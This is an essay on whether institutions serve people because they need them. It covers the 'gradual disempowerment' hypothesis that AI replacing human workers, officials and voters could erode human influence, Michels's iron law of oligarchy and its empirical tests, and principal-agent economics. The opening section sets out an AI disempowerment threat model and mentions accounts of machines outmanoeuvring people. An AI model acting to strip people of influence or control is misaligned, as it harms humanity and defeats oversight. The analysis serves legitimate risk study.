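# How well institutions serve people even with full human participation

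## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

Institutions are lasting organisations and systems of rules, such as states, political parties, public agencies, firms and markets, that produce outcomes for large numbers of people. Most of the people an institution affects, such as a hospital's patients, do not run it, so sociologists, political scientists and economists have long asked how well institutions serve people and why they do so at all. Serving people can mean producing what they want or producing what is good for them.

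One explanation for why institutions serve people is that institutions depend on them. A king who needs soldiers has to feed them, and a factory owner who needs workers has to pay them enough to keep them. On this view, institutions treat people decently largely because of their participation, meaning their part in an institution as workers, officials, soldiers, taxpayers, voters, members or customers. For most of history this idea had little practical importance, because no institution could do without people. It matters more now because artificial intelligence might in time fill many of those roles.

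The fullest recent statement of the dependence view is *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that followed a longer text by the same group, *Gradual Disempowerment*, released that January. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to name the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. Ordinary improvements in AI, which firms and governments adopt for ordinary reasons, would be enough to cause this. The hypothesis does not require the sudden loss of control described in most accounts of AI risk, in which machines outmanoeuvre people or turn on them together.

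### The six claims

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when what it pursues matches what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues carry the word over from machines to whole economies, states and cultures, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* they set out their argument as six claims. In plain words:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies shape people's future, and people's actions shape those systems in turn. At present the systems are "fairly aligned": by and large they reward and produce outcomes that people prefer. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
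2. Two influences keep them aligned. People steer the systems on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and human thinking, and this reliance ties them to the people who supply both. The influence of reliance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thinking, both influences weaken, and the outcomes may drift further from what people want.
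4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one aggravates trouble in the rest. A company with economic power can use it to bend regulation, and the new regulation can bring it more economic power.
6. If the systems go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events in any meaningful way. At the extreme they could not even secure their own survival, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

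The first two claims describe the present, and the other four are forecasts that don't all depend on that description in the same way. If institutions serve people badly today, people have less to lose when institutions stop needing them, so the forecast about lost reliance becomes less alarming. The forecast that AI will amplify existing faults becomes more alarming, because there are more faults to amplify. Rejecting the phrase "fairly aligned" therefore shifts the argument's emphasis from the first of these forecasts to the second, but doesn't refute the whole argument.

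### Steering and dependence

The explicit channel is people's deliberate influence on institutions, and the implicit channel is the pressure institutions face because they need people. Coffee, one of the paper's own examples, involves both. Growers, shippers, roasters and café owners in several countries work to supply a drinker whom almost none of them know. When she switches to a better café, she uses the explicit channel. The implicit channel operates because the businesses need people to pick, ship and brew the coffee, so they have to pay them, and those wages make the workers customers too.

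According to the paper, labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. These figures measure the same circuit, the first as a share of income and the second as a share of spending, so they should not be added together. If AI took over most work, labour's share would fall. Household spending would then fall too unless other income, such as a state payment, made up the difference, and firms would have more reason to produce for one another, for governments or for the owners of the machines.

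Both figures measure how much institutions depend on people, not how well they treat them. An economy can need labour as a whole while each employer can do without any particular worker, and a worker who is easily replaced has little bargaining power unless she joins with others. The 60% also includes the pay of surgeons and chief executives as well as cleaners. The coffee chain responds only to wants backed by money, so someone who can pay gets a cup even if she hardly wants it, while someone who can't pay goes without.

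States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Tax revenue comes largely from residents' work and spending, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a ministry can't collect or inspect anything if its officials stay home. This dependence gives people influence, and citizens also have an explicit channel in elections. The two channels may overlap, because part of the force of a vote comes from what people could withhold if a government ignored the result. This may help explain why *Position* expects both channels to weaken at once. It gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, and its lay summary says that such a state would have little incentive to secure its citizens' representation.

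Culture is the third system in their account. Beliefs, songs and habits have so far needed human minds to carry them, and a custom that quickly killed all its followers would die out with them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would fail if they tried to use a system that still worked to repair one that did not, for example by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. They give two reasons. A firm or government that keeps people in their jobs for the people's sake loses ground to rivals that do not. The firms that gain from replacing people also have the motive and, increasingly, the money to influence the state and public opinion, which are supposed to restrain them. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. This last point depends on the claim that institutions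 serve people because they need them. An obedient AI system carries out the wishes of the firm or ministry that runs it. If that firm or ministry took account of people because it needed them, the system's obedience does not give it another reason to do so once the need is gone.

The argument's reliance on the implicit channel is clearest in the lay summary, which says that alignment between societal systems and human interests has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, gave the historical version in an interview released in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination turned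 out to be the most effective recipe for growth. According to Robert Wiblin's written summary of the conversation, Duvenaud attributes democracy mainly to competition between states and their need for educated workers and soldiers, and little to moral enlightenment.

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud also said. This is a weaker claim than "fairly aligned". It sets a minimum, because an institution that treats the people it needs too badly stops functioning, but it leaves open how far above that minimum people live. A plantation owner who needs field hands has a reason to keep them alive and able to work, even if they are enslaved. Something more has to explain schools, pensions and free speech, and Duvenaud suggests economic growth, since free and educated people produce more. Whether that is the main explanation is a question for historians. But by calling need the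 only reason, he leaves no room for other common explanations, such as religious conviction, law and organised protest, except where these drew their strength from people's usefulness.

### Drift with people in every post

*Gradual Disempowerment* narrows its premise in a footnote, which says that alignment is a matter of degree and that the paper does not claim existing systems are just. This qualification is reasonable, and it means that a list of injustices, however long, cannot refute the premise by itself. It also makes the premise hard to test, because the paper does not define how much alignment counts as "fairly" aligned.

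The scale matters because an older literature gives a much gloomier account of institutions in which a person fills every post. Much of it uses two terms from economics and law. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf somebody else, the agent, acts. Patients are the principals of their surgeons, shareholders of managers, and party members of party leaders. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and has purposes of her own, and the principal cannot watch her constantly. Agency loss is economists' term for the resulting gap between what the principal gets and what a perfectly faithful agent would have delivered. Public institutions link several such relations, with voters choosing legislators, legislators overseeing ministers and ministers directing officials, so a little unfaithfulness at each link can add up to a large gap between what voters want and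 how officials handle their cases.

Drift is the movement of an institution's conduct away from the people it is there to serve. Writers have found it in political parties, government agencies and firms. The sociologist Robert Michels thought the rule of a few over the many was so regular in parties that he called it an iron law. These accounts involve no machines, only people, such as the leader who cannot be removed from office and the delegates who keep re-electing him.

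Kulveit and colleagues hold that human participation has been necessary for alignment, while the literature on drift holds that it is not sufficient. Both can be true, but they disagree about how much the need for people helps. If institutions that need people at every turn still give them little of what they want, then that need does little to align institutions with people, and losing it would do less harm than the phrase "fairly aligned" implies. However, the little that people get may include the things that keep them alive, in which case a small loss on a scale of satisfaction could do very great harm.

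### Four yardsticks

Saying that an institution serves people well implies a comparison, which often goes unstated. Four standards are common. The first is a perfect servant, which would have the same means as the institution but no purposes of its own. The second is the institution's own past, and the third is a similar institution that needs or consults people less. The fourth and least demanding is chance, the result people would get if nobody took them into account.

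A public health service shows how much depends on the choice. Imagine one that lives on general taxation, has an elected minister at its head and promises every patient an operation within eighteen weeks. It keeps the promise for 65 patients in every 100. (All the figures in this example are imaginary.)

The service does poorly compared with a perfect servant. With the same surgeons, beds and money, a service that cared only about its patients might treat 85 of them, twenty more than the real one does. Those twenty wait because managers put easy cases first to improve their statistics, or because a prestigious hospital keeps operating theatres that another town needs more. The right comparison is 85 rather than 100, because even devoted staff cannot operate without an anaesthetist. Any real institution will fall short of one that has no constraints. However, nobody can observe the perfect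 servant, so the figure of 85 is an estimate, and disputes about the service easily become disputes about the estimate.

Whether the service has improved depends on which year it is compared with. It does much better than twenty years ago, when it kept its promise for 50 patients in 100, but worse than five years ago, when it did so for 75. Improvement over time is also weak evidence that a service does what patients want. New techniques shorten operations whether or not managers pay more attention to patients, so a service could treat more people each year while drifting further from what they ask of it. Similarly, people in a society can grow richer under institutions that follow their wishes rather badly, if technology or trade improves fast enough to hide the shortfall.

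Suppose a neighbouring territory has a health service funded by mineral revenue and staffed by foreign doctors on short contracts, and voters have no say over its board. It treats 45 patients in 100 within eighteen weeks. The first service does well by comparison, treating twenty more in every 100 than a service that neither needs the local population nor consults it. Only this comparison bears on the cause, because it tests what dependence and voting add. It is also the hardest to make fairly, since the territories may differ in wealth, age or the effects of mining on people's lungs, and any of these could produce the gap. Nor does it separate the effect of dependence from that of voting. For that, an investigator would also need a service that depends on people without consulting them and one that consults people without depending on them.

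Performance can also be compared with chance. If the service drew lots to decide who goes first, urgent patients would get their operation in time as often as everyone else, 65% of the time. If the actual figure for urgent patients is 67%, sorting patients by need has helped them little more than a lottery would have. The same comparison applies to studies of government policy. On a question with two possible answers, a coin toss agrees with the majority half the time, so a government that sides with the majority 55% of the time does only slightly better than chance.

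The same service falls well short of serving people perfectly, is better than at one point in its past and worse than at another, is far better than its neighbour, and is hardly better than a lottery. These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions, and people who argue about institutions often have different questions in mind. Studies of drift mostly measure how far agencies fall short of perfect service. The word "only" in the lay summary makes a different claim, about what would happen to people if institutions did not need them, and the relevant comparison for that claim is the neighbouring territory. Evidence that agencies fall far short of perfect service does not show that they would treat people no worse if they could manage without them, and evidence that people fare badly under regimes that do not need them does not show that institutions that do need them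 serve them well.

### Wants, interests and outsiders

The wording of Kulveit and colleagues' paper shows how easily the two senses of "serving" can be confused. They wrote in the January 2025 abstract that reliance on people produces implicit alignment with "human interests". They changed this to "human preferences" in the abstract of the conference version, but its lay summary still has "human interests".

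People's wants can differ from their interests. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus and help to breed resistant bacteria. A health service that hands them out on request will do well in satisfaction surveys but badly in mortality tables ten years later, and one that refuses will do the reverse. Some researchers measure wants, using votes, surveys and purchases, while others measure interests, using measures such as length of life, income and literacy. Two careful studies of the same institution can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

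The two channels also convey different information. A vote or a purchase conveys what people want, at least among the options on offer. Dependence conveys much less. An employer who needs healthy and skilled workers has a reason to look after their health and training for as long as doing so is profitable, but no particular reason to ask their opinions on anything else. If institutions serve people mainly because they depend on them, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, they should protect people's interests better than they satisfy their wants, and protect only the interests that make people useful. Care for the old and the incurably ill is hard to explain this way. Institutions that spend heavily on people who will never work or fight again are responding to something besides need, perhaps the votes of the old themselves or the affection of relatives whose work and votes still count.

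Both senses are open to abuse. Institutions partly shape what people want, through schooling, advertising and the press, and an institution that teaches people to want what it already provides can match their wants perfectly without changing anything it does. Kulveit and colleagues raise this worry when they write that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. Surveys could then show growing satisfaction while people's influence disappeared. The appeal to people's interests can be abused because somebody has to decide what is good for them, and rulers have usually been willing to do so. Both measures also leave out people's power to decide things for themselves. A wise guardian might give a population everything it wants and needs and never let it decide anything. Judged by outcomes, the guardian would serve people very well, but they would still be disempowered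 in the sense that gives the hypothesis its name.

It also matters which people an institution serves. A health service's members are its nurses, doctors and managers, while its patients are mostly outsiders. Short shifts and early retirement may benefit the staff but make patients wait longer. Other people have no claim on the service at all, such as an undocumented migrant who falls ill in its district. States similarly distinguish citizens from foreigners, and firms distinguish their shareholders from the people living downstream of the plant. "Human preferences" in general include those of all these people, so an institution can be well aligned with its members and do great harm to everybody else. The dependence view even leads us to expect this, because if institutions treat people well when they need them, the people they don't need should fare worst. A trading company that pays its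 clerks generously while plundering a colony would fit the theory.

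## Michels's iron law of oligarchy and its tests

Before the First World War the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) depended on its members. They paid its subscriptions, attended its meetings and elected its officers, so they had both the explicit and the implicit channel of influence. Robert Michels, a former member, nevertheless concluded that a few officials formed an oligarchy, a small group that has lasting control of an organisation and that the members cannot in practice remove or direct. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that every large organisation becomes an oligarchy, however democratic its rules.

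### Why he chose the Social Democrats

Finding oligarchy in the conservative parties of imperial Germany would have shown little, because a few men openly ran them. But the SPD elected its officers and believed in equality. Michels reasoned that if oligarchy appeared even there, organisations that cared less about democracy could hardly escape it. He called its presence in revolutionary parties "conclusive proof" of a tendency towards oligarchy in every organisation that pursues definite ends.

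Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020) describes the SPD as the largest, richest and best organised socialist party in the world, and in 1912 it won a third of the national vote. Michels shared the Marxist belief that the most advanced party showed the others their future. The SPD also promised to make the German state democratic, at a time when Prussia still gave more voting power to people who paid more tax. The way the party governed itself was therefore evidence of how it would govern Germany.

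The SPD was an easier case for Michels's law than it looked, though. It was unusually committed to democracy, but it was also unusually bureaucratic, and Michels held that bureaucracy produces oligarchy. He said that conservative tendencies had gone furthest in the German party because its organisation was so solid. His own experience of the party was also fairly narrow. He had been active in Marburg, a small university town where, according to Drochon, artisans and independent craftsmen dominated the branch and its many printing workers tended to defer to educated men like Michels. Industrial workers in Berlin may have been harder to lead.

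### From delegation to oligarchy

Michels's argument starts from the size of organizations. A party can't easily gather a thousand members at regular intervals, and it can't gather ten thousand at all. Nor can every member look into every dispute. A few people therefore have to act for the rest, and at first the members control them closely. Michels describes an Italian farm workers' movement whose leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief. Its representative could negotiate over wages only after every member had signed his written authority. Many early English trade unions appointed delegates in rotation or by lot. Such methods depend on any member being able to do the job, and the unions gave them up as the job became more complicated.

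Michels presents delegation as a necessity, and this part of his argument is strong. Technology has removed some of the obstacles he listed, such as the limited reach of an orator's voice, and ten thousand people can now vote on a proposal in an afternoon. But they still can't each spend the weeks it takes to understand a pension scheme or a wage agreement.

Delegates then acquire advantages that ordinary members lack. They learn finance, law, parliamentary procedure and how to word a motion so that a hostile meeting passes it. They also run the party newspaper and travel at the party's expense to put their case. The SPD opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train its officials. Of 141 students whom Michels counted in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels thought the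 school unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members.

Michels thought leaders drew their power mainly from becoming very hard to replace after enough years in office. A leader who knows this can threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after quarrelling with the party's rank and file over a general strike, which the deputies opposed. Constituency voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels saw this as an oligarchic manoeuvre made to look democratic. But the voters were a much larger group than the party's members, and they may simply have agreed with the deputies about the strike.

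Some of these advantages are unavoidable, since anyone who does a difficult job for years becomes better at it than people who don't. But control of the newspaper and the treasury depends on the rules and on whether a rival group can print its own paper, so here Michels had found a tendency rather than a law.

Michels applied the dependence view to the leaders. The party could lose any one member as easily as an employer can replace a single worker, but it could not easily lose its experienced parliamentarians. Like workers, members had power only when they acted together, and organizing them to do so was largely the leaders' job.

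Members also leave party business to their leaders. Michels estimated that enrolled members made up between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters, and only a small part of them went to meetings regularly. Most had jobs and families, and many were grateful to the veterans who had suffered under Bismarck's laws against the socialists. In some German branches the leaders took turns going to the party congress, and at each selection meeting a prominent member proposed the leader whose turn it was. Michels says the others seldom objected and often did not notice.

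Michels thought this passivity was incurable because he believed the masses cannot govern themselves. Yet he also wrote that wider education makes members better at controlling their leaders, and that leaders of the well-to-do have less freedom to act as they please than leaders of the poor. If passivity varies with education and income, it is a tendency that a richer society can perhaps weaken.

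The last change is in the leaders. A worker who becomes a paid official stops living as a worker, and his income depends on the party's survival. He may sincerely believe that what is good for the party is good for its cause, and so come to treat the organisation as an end in itself, which sociologists call goal displacement. Michels later used this idea to explain why most European socialist parties did not oppose the war in 1914, although their doctrine required it. He argued that the parties depended on their national states for their existence and could not risk a fight with those states.

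Observers who reject the law accept part of this description. *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, grants that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties and that workers who become functionaries typically cease to be working class. But goal displacement is the least certain part of Michels's argument. It depends on how an organisation pays its officials, whether they can return to their old trades, and whether the organisation's survival conflicts with its aims.

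Michels argued that the principal cause of oligarchy is that organisations cannot manage without leaders, leaving aside the leaders' habit of banding together and the members' gratitude and passivity. This is probably true, but it doesn't follow that organisations need the particular leaders they have. Michels acknowledged this when he wrote that a democratic party can't dispense with autocratic leaders but can at least change them. He added that old leaders who fear a younger rival take care to stay in touch with what members think.

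English readers know Michels's slogan as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but Drochon points out that the original German is milder and refers to a tendency to oligarchy. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori suggested renaming the iron law a bronze law.

### The printers' union

If the law allows no exceptions, one large organisation that stayed democratic would be enough to refute it. In the 1940s the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset thought he had found one in the International Typographical Union (ITU), which organised printers in the United States and Canada. He later studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published the results as *Union Democracy* in 1956. Most American unions of the time had one ruling group whose candidates kept winning elections, but the ITU had two permanent parties that competed for its national offices and regularly replaced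 each other in office.

Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied the union's history and interviewed more than 400 members to find out why. They agreed with Michels that all organisations tend towards oligarchy, so they looked for what had held that tendency back in this one. One reason was that local unions had founded the union and guarded their autonomy, so headquarters never controlled everything and an opposition always had somewhere to start. Once there were two parties, each had a reason to expose the other's misconduct. Members also came from similar backgrounds, so their disputes were less likely to split the union.

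The printers' social life mattered too. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers in clubs, lodges and sports leagues, where they learned to run meetings and heard union news that had not passed through the officers. Printing was also well paid and respected, so an officer who lost an election could return to the composing room without losing much money or standing.

Each of these conditions counters a particular part of Michels's argument. The clubs gave ordinary members skills and information that leaders elsewhere kept to themselves. The second party supplied replacements, so no leader was indispensable. Officers who could return to their trade had less reason to cling to their posts. The book therefore supports Michels's account of how oligarchy arises but refutes his claim that it always does.

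*Union Democracy* studies only one union, the International Typographical Union. The book selects the union because it was democratic and then explains its democracy by features found there, so it cannot show how often those features produce the same result elsewhere. The combination is also rare, since few unions have members who work nights together, belong to the same clubs and have a secure craft. Leaders who want to stay in office also have no reason to encourage a second party.

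New technology, rather than oligarchy, ended the ITU. From the 1960s onwards, photographic and then computerised typesetting eliminated much of the work its members had been trained to do. In 1974, while a strike could still do employers serious harm, its New York local accepted the new machines in return for guaranteed lifetime jobs for existing printers. The guarantee was a considerable success, but there was little reason to train new printers. The union shrank, and at the end of 1986 it merged into the Communications Workers of America. Its members had kept control of their organisation, but its power over employers came largely from the employers' need for printers.

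Michels linked rule by a few to the loss of radical aims, but a later study of American unions separated the two. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman's *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) compared local unions that had returned to vigorous recruitment and protest with others that had changed little. The locals that changed had usually gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders, some with experience in other protest movements, and the national union had pushed for the change. Established unions can evidently become more radical again, but much of the pressure came from above, so their revival is weak evidence that ordinary members had regained control.

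### Wikis

Case studies like these do not show how common oligarchy is. Measuring this requires many organisations of the same kind and a record of what happened inside each, which parties and unions rarely provide. Wikis, which are websites that volunteers write together and readers can edit, do keep such a record, because the software stores every change. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) used these records to examine 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted public wikis on all kinds of subjects, with data from Wikia's beginnings in 2004 to April 2010.

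Each wiki has administrators, users with special powers such as blocking other people. Shaw and Hill drew three predictions from Michels's argument. As a wiki gains contributors, it should become less likely to appoint new administrators. Its existing administrators should account for more of the activity on the pages where the community manages itself. They should also more often undo, or "revert", the work of experienced contributors, which would suggest that their aims were diverging from those of other committed members. Shaw and Hill tested each prediction with a statistical model that follows every wiki over time and accounts for wikis' different starting levels.

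All three predictions held on average. For each log-unit of growth in registered contributors, the odds that a wiki would add an administrator were 0.81 times as high. If these are natural logarithms, a log-unit means growth by a factor of about 2.7, and a wiki that grew twentyfold (about three log-units) would have a little over half its former odds of appointing anyone new (0.81³ ≈ 0.53). A larger community has more disputes to settle and more vandalism to clean up, so we would expect its odds to rise.

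The other two results are harder to interpret. In a short summary of the study, Shaw and Hill write that each 1% growth in accounts goes with 3% more administrative contributions by administrators and 5% more reverted work by experienced editors. If these figures are taken literally, administrators would be about eight times as active on a wiki that doubled in size, while total activity on its administrative pages stayed the same. That is hard to believe, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size. Reverts also don't necessarily reflect conflicting interests, because experienced editors make mistakes and get in each other's way more often on a crowded wiki.

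The pattern is still striking because these communities lacked much of what Michels blamed. Many of the wikis had little formal bureaucracy, and unhappy contributors could leave freely. The work was also voluntary, so entrenchment evidently does not require salaries. But the software may have contributed. The media scholar Nathan Schneider has argued that the tools most online communities use give lasting powers to a few people, such as administrators and moderators, and so produce what he calls "implicit feudalism". If he is right, the wikis show what happens when members have no ready means of dismissing their officers, which a different design could change. Shaw and Hill also found that some of their wikis were considerably more democratic than others, and they left the reasons to later research.

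Research on other volunteer projects has given mixed results. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) uses language-processing tools to study the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers develop free software. It compares the foundation's rules for ordinary participants with its rules for administrators, and reports that more rules applied to participants but that these were no more restrictive. This is a fairly weak test of Michels, who never claimed that oligarchs need unequal rules. In the SPD, members had the formal right to criticize everything their leaders did, but he thought this control was fictitious.

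A comparison of two Wikipedias comes closer to what members experience. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition, filled it with far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition was of similar size and age and faced similar threats, but largely avoided capture. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) draws on interviews with people from both communities to explain the difference. The Croatian edition was an attractive target, it had been slow to open its administration to newcomers, and its editors preferred personal and informal arrangements to formal ones.

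The last of these reasons is hard to reconcile with Michels's view that formal organisation leads to oligarchy. In the Croatian case, a clique took over where formal organisation was weak, because opponents had few procedures to invoke against it. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and participants may remember the causes of a takeover as simpler than they were. But the comparison suggests that rules and offices can protect members from their leaders as well as leaders from members.

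### What counts as oligarchy

These tests measure different things. Shaw and Hill counted appointments and reverts, Lipset and his colleagues looked at whether officers lost elections, and Michels used a wide range of evidence, from the age of officials to how chairmen put questions to a vote. The sociologist Darcy Leach, in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), traced much of the disagreement about the law to this looseness. Michels never defined oligarchy clearly or said what evidence would count against him. A defender can therefore answer any counterexample by pointing to some inequality of influence, since one always exists.

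Leach summarised the reasoning behind the law as "Bureaucracy happens. If bureaucracy happens, power rises. Power corrupts." She objected that each of these claims can fail, and proposed a narrower definition of oligarchy. Under her definition, an organisation is oligarchic when a minority holds entrenched and illegitimate power, through formal office or informal influence, and generally gets its way even against the majority's wishes. Officers whom members freely chose and can dismiss are not oligarchs merely because they make most of the decisions. The definition can also cover groups without offices, where a few old friends may decide everything before the meeting starts.

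By this standard, the Croatian Wikipedia was an oligarchy and the ITU was not. The 683 wikis are uncertain cases, because Shaw and Hill showed that a few people entrenched themselves but not that most contributors wanted something else. The SPD is uncertain for the same reason. Michels had plenty of evidence that its leaders stayed in office and controlled its meetings, but much less that the members wanted a different direction.

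Michels had a very strict idea of democracy. As Drochon explains, he followed Rousseau in holding that the people must in some sense rule directly, so any gap between leaders and followers already counted as a failure. Lipset objected that this makes large-scale democracy impossible by definition. John May, in *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (1965), went further and argued that Michels's book, read carefully, gives a favourable account of how compatible organisation and democracy are.

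Leach's definition relies on legitimacy, which is difficult to measure. Leaders who control the newspaper can also help create the consent that makes them legitimate, because a majority that has never heard the alternative will not object to what the minority does. The narrower test is still better for judging how well an institution serves people, because it depends on whose wishes prevail when they conflict.

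### Whether oligarchs serve their members badly

The evidence so far supports a strong tendency for a few people to entrench themselves in large membership organisations, with known exceptions. It does not show that entrenched leaders produce worse results for members. Max Weber, Michels's mentor and one of the founders of sociology, made this point in a letter of December 1910, after reading an advance copy of the book. He asked whether the shoemaker who makes his boots is therefore his master. The shoemaker has power over Weber because he knows how to make boots, and Weber has power over the shoemaker because he pays him. Party officials know more than the members, but they depend on the members' votes and fees.

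Weber's reply changes how we should read the SPD's drift from revolution. Michels thought the party's leaders had betrayed a revolutionary working class. But he took the idea that the workers were revolutionary from Marxist theory, and many seem to have preferred shorter hours and better insurance. If so, the leaders who concentrated on reform were doing what members wanted, even though they were departing from the party's official programme. A leadership can also be more radical than the people it claims to lead, as the Bolsheviks were after 1917. Whether an organisation has moved away from its founding aims is therefore a separate question from whether it has moved away from its members, but Michels tended to treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

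None of this proves that entrenched leaders serve members well. The Croatian administrators did not serve the editors they blocked, or readers who wanted an accurate encyclopedia. To settle the question for organisations in general, researchers would have to do what neither Michels nor Shaw and Hill did: ask members what they want, record what the organisation does, and compare oligarchic organisations with democratic ones.

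Another reply to Michels accepts his account of parties but disputes what it implies for the state. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), defined democracy as a method by which would-be leaders gain the power to decide by competing for people's votes. Under this definition, a party need not be democratic internally, much as a shop's customers don't need to elect the manager when they can go to another shop. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued similarly in 1989 that even if every party is an oligarchy, a system of competing parties need not be one.

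Michels had partly anticipated them. In the 1915 English edition he named two forces that could moderate oligarchy: the habit of criticism that democracy encourages and the growth of many competing parties. Drochon notes that later scholars have mostly overlooked this passage, and that Michels removed the list from the 1925 edition, by which time he was moving towards Italian fascism.

Competition protects people only when they have at least two organisations that could plausibly win, enough information to tell them apart, and an easy way to switch. National elections in many countries roughly meet these conditions, although we need evidence about policy to tell how far the winners then do what voters want. Trade unions, professional bodies and housing cooperatives often have no rival, so a dissatisfied member can only leave or put up with it. The ITU was unusual because its members had set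 up competition within the union.

Competition also changes whom a party serves. Schumpeter's argument concerns voters, whereas Michels wrote about party members, who by his estimate were at most a tenth as numerous. Members usually care more about the party's programme than its voters do, and many hold stronger views. Leaders who need to win elections may therefore overrule members to please the wider electorate. The members are then right to complain of oligarchy, even though it may be giving voters what they want. A party fully controlled by its members might serve them well but serve other people badly.

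## Why agents drift from the people they act for

Michels blamed the drift of party leaders partly on passive members and partly on what years in office do to people. Economists reach a similar result from weaker assumptions. In their account, when an agent has some aims of his own and knows some things that the people he acts for don't, he will usually serve them less well than he could, even if nobody is lazy, dishonest or foolish.

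### Hidden actions and hidden information

In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished hidden actions from hidden information. An action is hidden when the principal can't observe what the agent does and can't work it out from the result, because luck affects the result too. A patient, for example, can't check how careful her doctor was. If she gets worse, he may have been careless, or the illness may have been severe. Shareholders have the same difficulty with managers.

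Information is hidden when the agent has observed something that the principal hasn't. The principal may then see what the agent does without knowing whether it was the right thing to do. In a centrally planned economy, for example, the planners set each factory a target without knowing how much it could produce. The factory's managers know, but they have a reason to understate it, because a low target is easier to meet.

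Economists often call these problems moral hazard and adverse selection, terms they borrowed from insurance. Moral hazard arises when fire insurance makes people less careful with matches. Adverse selection arises when an insurer sells life insurance to everyone at one price, and people who know they are likely to die young buy the most of it. Voters face both problems, since they can't be sure which candidate is honest or what the winner does once in office.

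*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of relying on an agent into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent, through audits, budget limits and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends or gives up to reassure the principal, as when a manager pays for an outside audit or signs away some of his powers. Residual loss is the value the principal still loses after sensible monitoring and bonding because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would be best for the principal. All three count as agency loss, since a perfectly faithful agent would need no monitoring or bonding.

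Jensen and Meckling's main example is an owner who runs his own firm and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar of the firm's money spent on a thicker office carpet costs him a dollar. If he sells 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him 95 cents, so he spends slightly more on carpet, and he spends more still as he sells more of the firm. They thought his weaker incentive to search for profitable new ventures was probably more important, though less visible. Companies give executives shares and bonuses largely to restore that incentive, with disputed results.

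### A farm and its tenant

In a farm example of the standard model of hidden action, a landlord sees the harvest but not the hours his tenant works. The tenant's effort is e, measured so that one unit of effort adds one unit of money to the value of the harvest. The harvest is then worth e plus noise from weather, pests and luck. The noise averages zero, and its variance, a measure of how widely it varies, is s².

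The landlord pays the tenant a fixed sum, a, plus a share, b, of the harvest. Effort e costs the tenant c e²/2, so each extra hour tires him more than the last. He also dislikes uncertain income, and r measures how strongly. If the harvest has standard deviation s, the risk in his share costs him r b² s²/2. The landlord is rich enough not to mind the risk. This is the simplest case of the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991).

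An extra unit of effort earns the tenant b and costs him c e, so he stops when the two are equal, at e = b/c. The surplus, meaning the total gain that the two men have to divide, is the value of the effort minus what the effort and the risk cost the tenant:

e − c e²/2 − r b² s²/2

A slightly larger share raises this surplus at the rate (1 − b)/c, because the tenant works harder, and lowers it at the rate r b s², because he bears more risk. The best share balances the two effects:

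b = 1/(1 + r c s²)

If r, c and s² all equal 1, the best share is 0.5. Other shares do worse:

| Tenant's share (b) | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the landlord could see the tenant's effort, he would offer a fixed wage for one full unit of it. The tenant would bear no risk, and the surplus would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When the landlord can't see the effort, the best contract yields half the effort and half the surplus. Half of the lost 0.25 comes from the lower effort and half from the risk the tenant bears.

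The loss remains even though both men act sensibly. The landlord could get full effort by letting the tenant keep the whole harvest in return for a fixed rent. But the tenant would then bear all the risk of a bad summer, and with these numbers he would accept the lease only if the rent were zero. A plain wage would protect him from the weather but give him no reason to work harder. He might promise to work harder, but the landlord could not tell afterwards whether he had. Any contract between them must give up some effort or put some risk on the tenant, and the half share loses the least in total.

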